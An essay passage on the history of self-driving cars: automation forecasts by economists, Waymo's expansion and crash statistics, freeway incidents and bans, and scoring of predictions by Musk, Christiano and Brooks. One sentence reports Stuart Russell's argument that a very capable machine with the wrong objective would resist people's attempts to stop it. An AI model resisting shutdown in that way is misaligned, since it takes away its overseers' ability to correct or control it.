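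Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, became one of the pair's best-known critics. He thought driverless cars were a minor invention compared with the car itself, and that robots could either think or walk but not both. He pointed out that US productivity had grown by 2.36 per cent a year from 1891 to 1972, but by only 1.59 per cent a year over the next 40 years, when computers spread. Prospect replied that productivity had also taken about three decades to respond to electric light and the petrol engine. The argument was mostly about the machines' economic value. A driverless car could be a great advance in perception and still add little to national output, so Gordon's figures are weak evidence of how capable the machines were.

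### Did Google take shortcuts?

Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that Google's engineers had succeeded without "taking any shortcuts" around the difficulties Levy and Murnane had listed. As evidence, they mentioned the huge amounts of data Google had collected for Maps and Street View, which gave the cars a great deal of information about the roads ahead.

In *Dancing with Robots*, Levy and Murnane (2013) wrote that Google had simplified driving by giving its car hand-edited maps of the limited number of roads on which it was testing, and a human driver for emergencies. They explained that much computerised work consists of complicated tasks that people have first simplified by imposing structure on them. Amazon, for example, makes customers click a button and type a surname into a box marked "last name", so it doesn't have to work out what they want from a chatty email. A car factory sets the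 windscreen and the frame in exact positions before the robot arm moves.

The MIT economist David Autor, who had written about Polanyi's paradox, argued in 2014 and 2015 that the self-driving car depended on prepared maps and a controlled environment. He said a person had to take over when the street differed from what the engineers had specified, and he compared the car to a train running on invisible tracks.

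The two sides agreed about what Google had built but disagreed about which task it had done. Frey and Osborne wrote that storing the road network on board dramatically simplified navigation, and they counted that as a solution. On their view, the task was to carry someone along a street the company had already surveyed, so making a map first was ordinary engineering. The other side had in mind what a truck driver does on arriving at a junction for the first time, which Google had not achieved.

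Autor's comparison fits the fixed parts of the street better than the moving ones. A map shows lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, but not the oncoming cars that made the left turn hard in Levy and Murnane's example. The cars' reliance on maps does explain why they could not simply be sent to another city.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that Google kept someone behind the wheel to comply with driving laws, while Levy and Murnane wrote that the person was there to deal with emergencies. Levy and Murnane's explanation fits the record better, since the people on board did sometimes have to take over. "Largely met" was therefore a strong claim to make about a car that still needed a human backup.

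Levy and Murnane also gave an example of what the cars still lacked. When a softball rolls into the street, a laser measures an object three and a half inches across, too small to be dangerous, while an experienced driver brakes because a child may be running after it. A programmer who thought of this case could quickly write a rule for it, but drivers know thousands of such facts, and somebody has to think of each one unless the software can learn them.

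Economists also disagreed about why their predictions had been too cautious. In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane had argued that computers could do only tasks whose rules people can state, and Autor later accepted that machine learning could infer unstated rules. Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, replied that many machines don't follow human rules of any kind. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its winning moves broke a rule of thumb that human players had followed for centuries. Susskind concluded that people's ability to explain how they do a task is a poor guide to whether a machine can do it.

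Google's early cars support Susskind better than he may have intended, because they judged gaps in traffic by measurement rather than a driver's intuition. But his dating shows how easily people overstated the case. He wrote that a type of driverless car appeared two years after the 2003 paper had ruled out automated driving, and he can only have meant the 2005 desert race. The 2003 paper was about city traffic, and Stanley, which won that race, never encountered a moving vehicle. In a footnote, for which he thanks Levy, Susskind concedes that the early cars had a low level of automation.

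### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

Economists had divided work into routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and non-routine tasks, and the 2003 paper had classed driving through city traffic as non-routine. In 2013 Frey, an economist, and Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, cited Google's driverless car as evidence that non-routine tasks could now be automated too. They argued that, given enough data, it was already largely possible to automate almost any task unless it required difficult perception and handling of objects, creativity, or social intelligence.

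They then estimated how many jobs had none of these obstacles, in four steps:

1. They took descriptions of 702 occupations, covering 138 million American jobs, from a US Department of Labor database called O\*NET.
2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked the 70 occupations they felt surest about and labelled each one either automatable or not. The question was whether the best equipment of the day could do all of the job's tasks, assuming that enough data was available.
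3. They described each occupation by nine scores from the database. Three concerned handling (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped working spaces), two concerned creativity, and four concerned dealing with people.
4. A learning program worked out how the scores related to the 70 labels and gave all 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.

Occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7 counted as high risk, and they employed 47 per cent of American workers, or about 65 million people. Another 19 per cent worked in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, so a cut-off of 0.3 would have raised the headline figure to 66 per cent.

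The researchers trained the program on half of the labelled jobs and tested it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Given one job labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the automatable one higher about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is a good result, but the labels were the researchers' own opinions, so it shows that their judgements were consistent without showing that they were correct. If they were too optimistic about what machines could do in 2013, the program learned that optimism and applied it to the other 632 occupations.

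*RoboTruckers*, a draft chapter of a book on the trucking industry, gives the paper's figure for truck drivers as 79 per cent. None of the nine scores measures how hard it is to understand a busy street. The three that stand for perception and handling are about hands and cramped spaces, so a job that consists of watching the road all day can look easy to automate on all three. The high figure therefore rests largely on the assumption that machines had solved perception in driving, and the evidence for that was Google's car.

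Frey and Osborne were more careful than many people who quoted them. They said they were estimating what was technically possible, not forecasting employment, and that the jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Prospect reported the figure as 47 per cent of jobs at high risk in the next two decades. The magazine also called the model crude because people often work alongside machines instead of losing to them, as when teams of chess players using computers beat the best computers. That is a fair point about what happens to jobs, but it does not address the labels, which were the weakest part of the method.

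### Robot trucks

The most alarming forecasts were about truck driving. A 2016 White House report estimated that self-driving vehicles would threaten or substantially alter 80 to 100 per cent of heavy-truck driving jobs, or 1.3 to 1.7 million. That year a truck drove itself 120 miles across Colorado to deliver 50,000 cans of beer, but according to *RoboTruckers* it was accompanied by a safety driver, four state patrol cars, three company vehicles and two tow trucks.

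Frank Levy's best-known example of work that computers could not easily do was a truck driver turning left. In *Computers and populism*, Levy (2018) expected the jobs lost to self-driving long-distance trucks over the next five to seven years to be "modest but visible". This forecast partly fit his earlier view, since long-distance trucks spend most of their time on highways, and in 2004 he and Murnane had already made an exception for highly structured situations.

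He was mainly interested in the political effects. He expected automation to hit blue-collar and clerical workers in the middle of the wage scale hardest, and he thought a populist candidate could win support by setting truck drivers and call-centre workers against software developers. He thought cleaners and home carers were safer because their work involves unpredictable movement and conversation. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Which Jobs Will be Affected By Automation Over the Next 5–7 Years?* summarises his figures, which show that the occupations most exposed to automation and offshoring, including transport, shrank from 39.2 to 33.3 per cent of US employment between 2000 and 2016. Self-driving trucks can't have caused that decline, since none was yet in regular commercial service.

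Later work by others also found the forecasts too high. *Truck-Driving Jobs* (Gittleman and Monaco, 2020) concluded that media accounts of millions of jobs about to vanish were overstated. People often misread the official statistics and counted too many truck drivers. Long-distance haulage, the easiest part of trucking to automate, provides only a minority of the jobs. Drivers also do much besides driving, and someone would still have to do it. According to *RoboTruckers*, this other work includes checking the temperature of refrigerated food, securing loads, inspecting the truck twice a day, making repairs and dealing with customers. A machine that could drive as well as any human would still not do a trucker's whole job, which is a problem for any method that classifies whole occupations as either automatable or not.

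### The cars in writing about advanced AI

Most of these writers were concerned with jobs. Fewer people took driverless cars as a sign that human-level AI was coming, and those who knew the cars best tended not to.

Scientific American's special report on AI (June 2016) opened by crediting "the promise of driverless cars", together with software that teaches itself new skills, with reviving artificial intelligence and the fear that machines might one day turn against us. The articles that followed gave this claim only limited support. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, attributed the revival to deep learning, and his examples of its success were mainly speech recognition, image recognition and Go. He mentioned driving as a skill that people cannot turn into explicit instructions and that machines might learn by imitating good drivers. His account fits the history better than the opening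 line does, because Google's cars were on the road two years before the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012.

Steven Shladover, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, had worked on automated driving since the 1980s. In an article, he complained about the public's expectations and wrote that journalists and marketing departments used words like "driverless" for everything from lane-keeping to cars that need no human at all. He thought cars that could drive anywhere were many decades away, but that cars restricted to particular conditions would come much sooner.

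Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, did not mention self-driving cars in his article about the danger of superintelligent machines. He argued that a very capable machine with the wrong objective would resist people's attempts to stop it, whenever such a machine might arrive. He used nuclear physics to show that experts can be wrong about timing. Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next day. Someone could accept these arguments and still consider driverless cars a minor achievement.

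McAfee also treated the two questions separately. He told Mangu-Ward in their interview that a highly functional autonomous vehicle was easily possible within five to ten years, but that we were "multiple Watson and Crick moments away" from anything like the machines in the *Terminator* films. He meant that it would take several discoveries as fundamental as the structure of DNA. Asked which recent advance was the most startling, he chose a DeepMind program that had learned to play dozens of Atari video games when told only to raise the score, rather than the car he had ridden in. Google's car relied on what its engineers had built into it, so its skill at driving was little evidence of what it could learn on its own.

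Levy had a similar reason for not worrying about human-level AI. In *The Future of Work*, an essay for Pacific Standard magazine, he called the media's picture of AI "wildly excessive". He wrote that computers were still limited to structured problems, whereas people move easily from one problem to a related one because they can draw correct conclusions from very little data. He said he would start to worry when computers could do that.

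## Why did driverless taxis take so long after the first demonstrations?

Every self-driving car that Google had on the road in 2010 carried someone who could take over. The public could not ride without that person until ten years later. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless taxi services in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

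The service grew slowly at first. In 2020 Waymo's cars drove about 74,000 miles in Phoenix with no driver, roughly as far as five or six American motorists drive in a year. Waymo (2023) announced its first million driverless miles in February 2023, 14 years after the project began. Its cars drove the next 270 million in less than three and a half years.

On 24 February 2026 Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, bringing its total to ten metropolitan areas (Waymo, *Ready to Ride*). By November it had 15 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). Waymo puts its trips at over half a million a week (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide*, 2026).

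Each company allows its cars to drive themselves only within a service area, which is defined by a mapped zone and a set of conditions. No car yet drives itself everywhere a person can. Phoenix was a sensible place to start because its wide streets and dry weather remove many of the difficulties a car would meet elsewhere.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he had taken a perfect ride in one of Google's cars around Palo Alto in about 2014. At the time, he thought the technology was very close.

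One trouble-free ride is weak evidence that a self-driving car is reliable. If a safety driver has to take over once every 1,000 miles on average, the car will still complete about 98 per cent of 20-mile rides without help. If the driver has to take over every 100 miles, the car will complete about 82 per cent. A passenger on one ride can't tell these cars apart, and neither is close to ready to drive without a safety driver.

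Karpathy described the work that remained as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 per cent of the time has its first nine, one that works 99 per cent of the time has two, and so on. In his experience each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. For a car, the nines translate into distances:

| Share of miles without a failure | Average distance between failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 miles |
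| 99% | 100 miles |
| 99.9% | 1,000 miles |
| 99.999% | 100,000 miles |
| 99.999999% | 100 million miles |

Stanley had reached only about 20 miles in the summer before its desert race. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have a crash that injures someone about once every 265,000 miles. Americans drive about 92 million miles for each road death.

A car that fails every 1,000 miles needs five more nines, or five tenfold improvements, before its failures are as rare as deaths on American roads. Karpathy thought his team at Tesla had got through two or three nines in five years, or about one every two years. At that rate, five would take a decade. His figures are a recollection rather than a measurement, and a car doesn't need all five nines to be as safe as a person, since most failures would not kill anyone. But they show how a car could improve very quickly for years while passengers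 noticed hardly any difference.

Driverless taxis took so long because of the long tail, the many rare situations that together cause most of the remaining failures. Suppose ten common problems each make a car fail once every 1,000 miles, and 1,000 rare ones each make it fail once every million miles. The common problems together cause a failure every 100 miles, and the rare ones together cause one every 1,000. Engineers who fix the ten common problems make the car about eleven times more reliable. For the next tenfold improvement they have to fix 900 of the rare ones, and a test car must drive a million miles on average to meet any particular one.

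On those numbers, each extra nine of reliability would take far more work than the last, which is worse than under Karpathy's rule. Learned software may explain the difference, since one round of training can fix failures in many related situations.

A large fleet often encounters rare events. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the 220 million driverless miles its cars had covered by the end of March 2026 equal more than 250 human lifetimes of driving. The fleet drove about 51 million more miles in the next three months, or roughly 4 million a week. At that rate, something that happens to an ordinary driver once in a lifetime happens to Waymo's cars about four or five times a week.

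CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists some situations that Waymo's driverless taxis have handled badly. They drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, entered flooded streets in Georgia and Texas, shut down during a power cut in San Francisco, and disrupted traffic around the city's Fourth of July fireworks.

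### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

A company has to build a reliable car and also establish that it is reliable. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how much driving this would take. They started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose a driverless car is exactly as dangerous as that. Its chance of covering any one mile without a death is *R* = 0.9999999891, and its chance of covering *n* miles without one is *R*ⁿ. Testers want *n* to be so large that a car this dangerous would get through without a death only 5 per cent of the time:

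*R*ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln *R* ≈ 275 million miles

If a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, its owner can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or more than 40 years at Waymo's 2026 pace.

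By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, and it must have passed 275 million within days. It still had not met RAND's test, which requires 275 million miles free of deaths, because there had been deaths during Waymo's miles.

In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another vehicle died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo turning into a car park. Waymo told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that a passing car then struck the motorcyclist and left the scene. In August 2026, after the 271 million miles, an SUV in Dallas hit a man who had walked into the road and knocked him into a Waymo. The company told CBS News that the Waymo had already slowed to about 5 miles an hour (*Man dies after being hit by car*). Metzger (2026), in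 *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counted three fatal crashes by late August, none of them Waymo's fault.

Deaths that Waymo's cars did not cause should still count, because the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles also includes thousands of crashes in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong. Under a version of Kalra and Paddock's formula that allows for deaths, a fleet with two deaths needs about 578 million miles to show that it matches human drivers, and a fleet with three needs about 711 million.

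The two deaths don't show that Waymo is worse than people either. At the human rate, there would be about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average American driver would have two or fewer about 43 per cent of the time, so two deaths are consistent with a car that is somewhat better than people, equal to them or somewhat worse. Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles to compare death rates.

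The comparison is also less exact than the arithmetic. A death in a three-car crash counts once in the national figure, but if each car belonged to a different fleet, each fleet would have to count it. This makes Waymo look worse than it is. On the other hand, the national figure includes rural highways, where there are more deaths per mile, while Waymo operates in cities, and this makes Waymo look better. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so some of the 271 million miles were driven by versions it no longer uses.

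### Fewer injuries

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so it takes far fewer miles to measure their rate. Waymo reports that its driverless cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

Waymo's own researchers made this comparison, using a method they have published in peer-reviewed journals. They counted every crash in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo, regardless of fault. For human drivers, they used police records and official mileage estimates from the same counties, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes.

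They also adjusted the human injury rate upward, because Americans don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Even without this adjustment, which is a possible source of bias, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

The comparison with human drivers has limits. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it is not necessarily safer than a careful driver. The researchers could not adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo's cars are also often empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. But a hard enough crash sets off an airbag even in an empty car, and crashes that set off an airbag were also 82 per cent rarer.

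The biggest reduction in crashes between vehicles was at intersections. Human drivers would have had about 404 intersection crashes with injuries over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had 15. Levy and Murnane's left turn across traffic is therefore part of the driving these cars now do best. The reduction was smaller for rear-end collisions, from 169 to 88, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that in 48 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the Waymo.

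The IIHS study supports the main finding from outside the company. Its researchers looked at about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. Police-reportable crashes were 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The IIHS relied on Waymo's mileage figures, and it could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

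A 2026 report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans found that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's professional ride-hail drivers. Professional drivers are a harder standard than the average motorist, and arguably a fairer one for a taxi. But Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, points out that a single incident accounts for a third of the statistical case. If the case rests on three crashes, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4.

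### Accidents and bans

The worst early setback came in March 2018, when an Uber test car with a safety driver struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but its software never recognised her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The safety driver was not watching the road. *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, a page from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, lists Uber's safety culture and its supervision of safety drivers among the issues. Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and Uber sold its self-driving division less than three years later.

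Cruise, owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor until October 2023. That month a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ended up on top of her. It then pulled over, as it might sensibly do after most crashes, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide and, as Fortune (2024) reported, recalled them to update the software. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

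A Waymo made the opposite mistake two years later in Scottsdale, Arizona. A teenager got out of the car while it was moving, and it ran over his foot. It stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted it off. Clearing the road after the crash would have been right in Scottsdale but wrong in San Francisco, where the car should have stayed still. A driver could have told the difference by looking under the car.

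Freeway driving has been the most persistent problem. Dickmanns's vehicle drove itself along an autobahn in 1987, but Waymo did not offer driverless freeway rides to the public until November 2025. Dmitri Dolgov, the company's co-chief executive, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Most freeway miles are uneventful, but collisions there are more severe.

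A driverless car also can't safely stop on a freeway when something goes wrong. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not cleared to use. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. A driver who tried to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through the railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck reported back pain.

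On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled all 3,871 of its cars to change the software. According to the recall filing, the cars could put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or fail to recognise a construction zone. Freeway rides resumed at the end of July.

On 5 November three more Waymos drove into a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic, and officers had to block its way. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it showed it had fixed the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets (Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

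Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the November construction incidents. It could fairly cite its crash record, but that record covers only surface streets because the company has not driven enough freeway miles for a comparison, so it can't show whether the cars are safe around people working on a freeway.

The mistakes behind these incidents are also likely to be shared by many cars, which a crash rate doesn't show. A person who drives into a closure by mistake usually does so independently of other drivers, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so when one misreads a row of cones, others are likely to misread it too. Something similar may have happened in Wuhan, China, in April 2026, when driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped all over the city, some of them on freeways, and several crashes followed.

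### Takeovers, remote staff and empty cars

Before driverless services existed, journalists often judged progress by California's disengagement reports. The state required companies that tested with safety drivers to report how far their cars drove there and how often the driver took over or the software gave up control. By this measure, Baidu's cars did better than Waymo's in 2019. Baidu reported six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles, while Waymo reported 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,200.

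Six events are too few to support that ranking, because they are compatible with a true figure anywhere between about 8,000 and 49,000 miles. Each company also chose its own roads, and a car in quiet suburbs needs less help than one in central San Francisco. Companies could replay an event to work out whether the car would have coped, and their standards for what to report differed. A league table also gives safety drivers a reason to wait a little longer before taking over, which is dangerous.

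The distance between failures is a useful measure for a single team testing its own car, as Stanley's team did. It is a poor way to compare companies, and it cannot be used at all once a car has no driver to take over.

A driverless car can still get help from a person. If it can't work out which lane to use around an obstruction, it can stop and contact a remote worker, who may choose a lane or draw a path for it. The software does the steering and braking. Karpathy suggested to Patel that companies had not removed the driver but "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system.

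*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times between July and September 2026. That is about four stops for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. The cars drive about 1.5 million miles for each crash with an injury, so nearly all of these stops end in nothing worse than a delay. Waymo has turned many of the failures in the long tail into pauses. This is a good way to run a taxi service, but cars that need advice this often still seem less independent than human drivers.

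Hubbard also found that 47.9 per cent of Waymo's 33.3 million miles in California that quarter had no passenger, up from 41.1 per cent the quarter before. All taxis drive empty to their next customer, and these cars also return to a depot to charge, but those trips don't explain the increase, since total miles rose by 18 per cent while rides fell by 3 per cent. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, that it may have been preparing to open in new areas, or that the cars were badly spread out after the spring freeway pause. The pause seems the weakest explanation, because it covered more of the earlier quarter than of the later one. Waymo has to pay for the empty miles, and its cars need remote help at the same rate per mile as before.

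### What caused the delay?

The pandemic explains very little of the delay, about seven months out of ten years. Waymo suspended its Phoenix service in March 2020 and reopened it to the public in October, this time without drivers.

Regulation slowed some companies in some places. In California, companies needed separate permissions to test, to carry passengers and to charge them, and state regulators approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties only in August 2026. But Arizona's rules were much looser. Waymo was running cars with nobody in the driver's seat in a Phoenix suburb in 2017, but waited three more years to open the service to everyone there. The harshest official decisions, which stopped Uber, Cruise and Waymo's freeway service, were responses to accidents or near misses.

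Cost mattered more, particularly after 2020. The cars need expensive sensors, detailed maps, depots and remote staff, and Karpathy told Patel that the services were not yet economical. In 2018 Waymo announced deals for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans and 20,000 Jaguars, so it could have had far more than the 3,871 cars it recalled in 2026. Argo, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, closed in 2022. Cost helps explain why so few companies are left and why the survivors grew slowly. It doesn't explain the first ten years well, when Google was one of the richest companies in the world and operated only a few dozen cars.

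That leaves reliability as the main cause, and Waymo's freeway record supports this. The company had money, passengers and, until November 2026, permission, but it still had to withdraw its freeway service twice in a year because the cars drove into construction zones.

The need to prove reliability also delayed driverless taxis. From 2009 to 2015, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles, almost always with a person ready to take over. By RAND's formula, a fleet would need to drive nearly 4 million miles without an injury just to show that it injured people no more often than human drivers do. Even if Google's cars had been safe enough by 2015, they had not driven enough miles to show it.

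## How accurate were the forecasts?

In 2015 Chris Urmson, the head of Google's self-driving car project, told a TED audience that his elder son was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. Google's test cars had by then driven millions of miles too few to show that they were safe. When the deadline passed in late 2019, no family could buy a car that drove itself. Waymo's driverless taxis did not open to everyone, even in the suburbs of Phoenix, until October 2020.

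Urmson soon became more cautious. In 2016 he told a conference that estimates of three years and of thirty were both partly right, since the cars would reach easy places long before hard ones. By 2019 he was running another self-driving company, Aurora, and expected the technology to phase in over "30 to 50 years". The promise about his son concerned the first cars a family could use, while the 2019 forecast concerned how long driverless vehicles would take to spread, and nobody can score it before 2049.

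### Promises from company heads

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, repeatedly set new dates for self-driving cars. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did. In April 2019 he promised a million driverless Tesla taxis by the end of 2020, a forecast that the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee publicly doubted. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) reports that there were none on the road at the end of 2020 or a year later. In January 2022 Musk said he would be shocked if Tesla's software did not become safer than a human driver that year.

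Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October Musk said it would grow to 500 cars there by the end of the year, and in November he said the fleet would double, which Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, worked out as 60 cars. Musk also wanted the service in six more cities by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count it reached none. Over ten years the promised date slipped by about eight years, though it was never much more than two years away when promised. Musk also had a commercial interest in these forecasts. Brooks points out that the prospect of a car that could earn money as a taxi persuaded many Tesla buyers to pay for the software in advance.

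Other executives did no better. In 2017 Brooks copied a list of 20 predictions by car and technology companies from a website that collected them. Eighteen had come due by the start of 2026, and by his account none had come true. Every company faced the same unsolved problems, so one shared mistake could account for all 18 misses. If the predictions had been independent, each with an even chance of coming true, the chance of 18 misses would have been about one in 260,000. The website also had no reason to list executives who declined to name a date.

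Waymo's forecasts have been the most reliable among the companies, but not all of them were right. It promised five new cities for 2026 and opened in all of them by 24 February. In the same announcement, it said it was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year. In November it was providing a little over half that number.

### Christiano's bet

In early 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving taxis would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets, because nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed with him. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60 per cent. Christiano (2023) reported on the forum LessWrong that he had lost. Only Phoenix, from 2022, clearly met the terms. A reader listed eight cities where General Motors' Cruise was operating or had announced plans, but another replied that Cruise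 had a waiting list in San Francisco and limited many users to night-time rides in half the city. Three months later Cruise took its driverless cars off the road.

Christiano had spent 10 to 20 hours on the subject before betting. Looking back, he thought he should have said 30 to 40 per cent, and that 10 per cent would have been about as unreasonable as 60. The lost bets are weak evidence for that revision. The event had a 40 per cent chance of not happening under his original forecast and a 65 per cent chance under a forecast of 35 per cent, so the miss favours the lower forecast by a factor of only about 1.6. Betting against a dozen people doesn't strengthen the evidence, since all the bets were on the same event.

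In July 2023 a reader asked Christiano for a new forecast, and he gave a median of 2.5 years for ten of the 50 largest US cities to have self-driving cars that the public could hail. This meant he thought it equally likely to happen before or after January 2026. He had changed the figure from two years within a minute of posting, and told readers to take that as a sign of how stable the estimate was. Ten cities have since reached that point.

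Waymo's February openings brought it to ten metropolitan areas, but the tenth was Orlando. The city itself has roughly 330,000 people, too few to be among the 50 largest, although its metropolitan area is much bigger. Without Orlando, the tenth city was Nashville, which Waymo added in April. Counting San Jose separately would move the date back to February, since it is one of the largest cities in the country and lies inside Waymo's San Francisco Bay service area. On any of these counts, Christiano's forecast was off by one to three months.

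Christiano's forecast was further off if "a member of the public" means anyone. In Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, Waymo first invited selected riders from the tens of thousands who had downloaded its app, and said it would open to everyone later in the year. Christiano's readers had questioned in 2023 whether San Francisco counted, for the same reason. If Waymo opened to everyone on schedule, he was less than a year out on this stricter reading, which is still good for a forecast he said was based only on public announcements. He gave 3.5 years, or January 2027, for a harder version in which the service must cover more than half the commutes in each city, after allowing for days when the weather stops it.

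The second forecast was easier than the first because in 2016 no company had a driverless service, while in 2023 Christiano could see one running and read where its operator planned to expand next.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018, hoping to temper what he saw as wild expectations, and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. He predicted that some things would happen "by" a certain year, but for most he gave a "no earlier than" year, and for a few he wrote "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

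A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2028" can fail only if the event happens sooner. The prediction stays correct if the event never happens, so a list made up mostly of such predictions favors pessimists. Brooks, for example, predicted that freeway lanes reserved for driverless cars would not appear before 2021 and that garages where cars park themselves would not make money before 2023. Both predictions were correct, but in 2022 he asked whether he deserved any credit, since nobody had been working on either idea. He changed his mark for the lanes to "too optimistic".

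In January 2026 he judged his predictions "a little too optimistic" overall, but his largest error on cars was being too pessimistic. He had said that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo had something in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, eight years early. He still did not mark the prediction wrong, because people at Waymo sometimes advised the cars remotely and the cars were less flexible than human drivers about where they stopped. His own Waymo rides rarely ended right at his house.

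The point about remote help is partly valid, but Brooks overestimated how often the cars needed it. He wrote in January 2026 that people believed the cars got remote help every few miles. In California that summer, Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance about once every 206 miles.

Brooks also applied the standard unevenly. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, Brooks (2026) agreed to count services with remote helpers for this prediction. He declared it correct 18 months early because Waymo would have to grow from ten cities to fifty in 2027. By the same looser standard, his 2032 prediction had already failed, apart from the complaint about drop-off points, but he left it open.

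It was a little hasty to call Brooks's 50-city prediction early, because it still has a year to run. He will probably turn out to be right, but Waymo had 15 areas by November 2026, and one area can contain several of the 100 biggest cities, as the Phoenix area does with Mesa and Chandler.

He was too optimistic about robots, as he acknowledges. He had predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026, and none had by the middle of that year. He had predicted that the first demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a van to inside someone's front door would come no earlier than 2025. He had hoped to see one by now, and he no longer expects such a robot in service this decade. He had also predicted that robots able to help old people in and out of bed, wash them and take them to the toilet would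 not arrive before 2028, and he now expects them much later.

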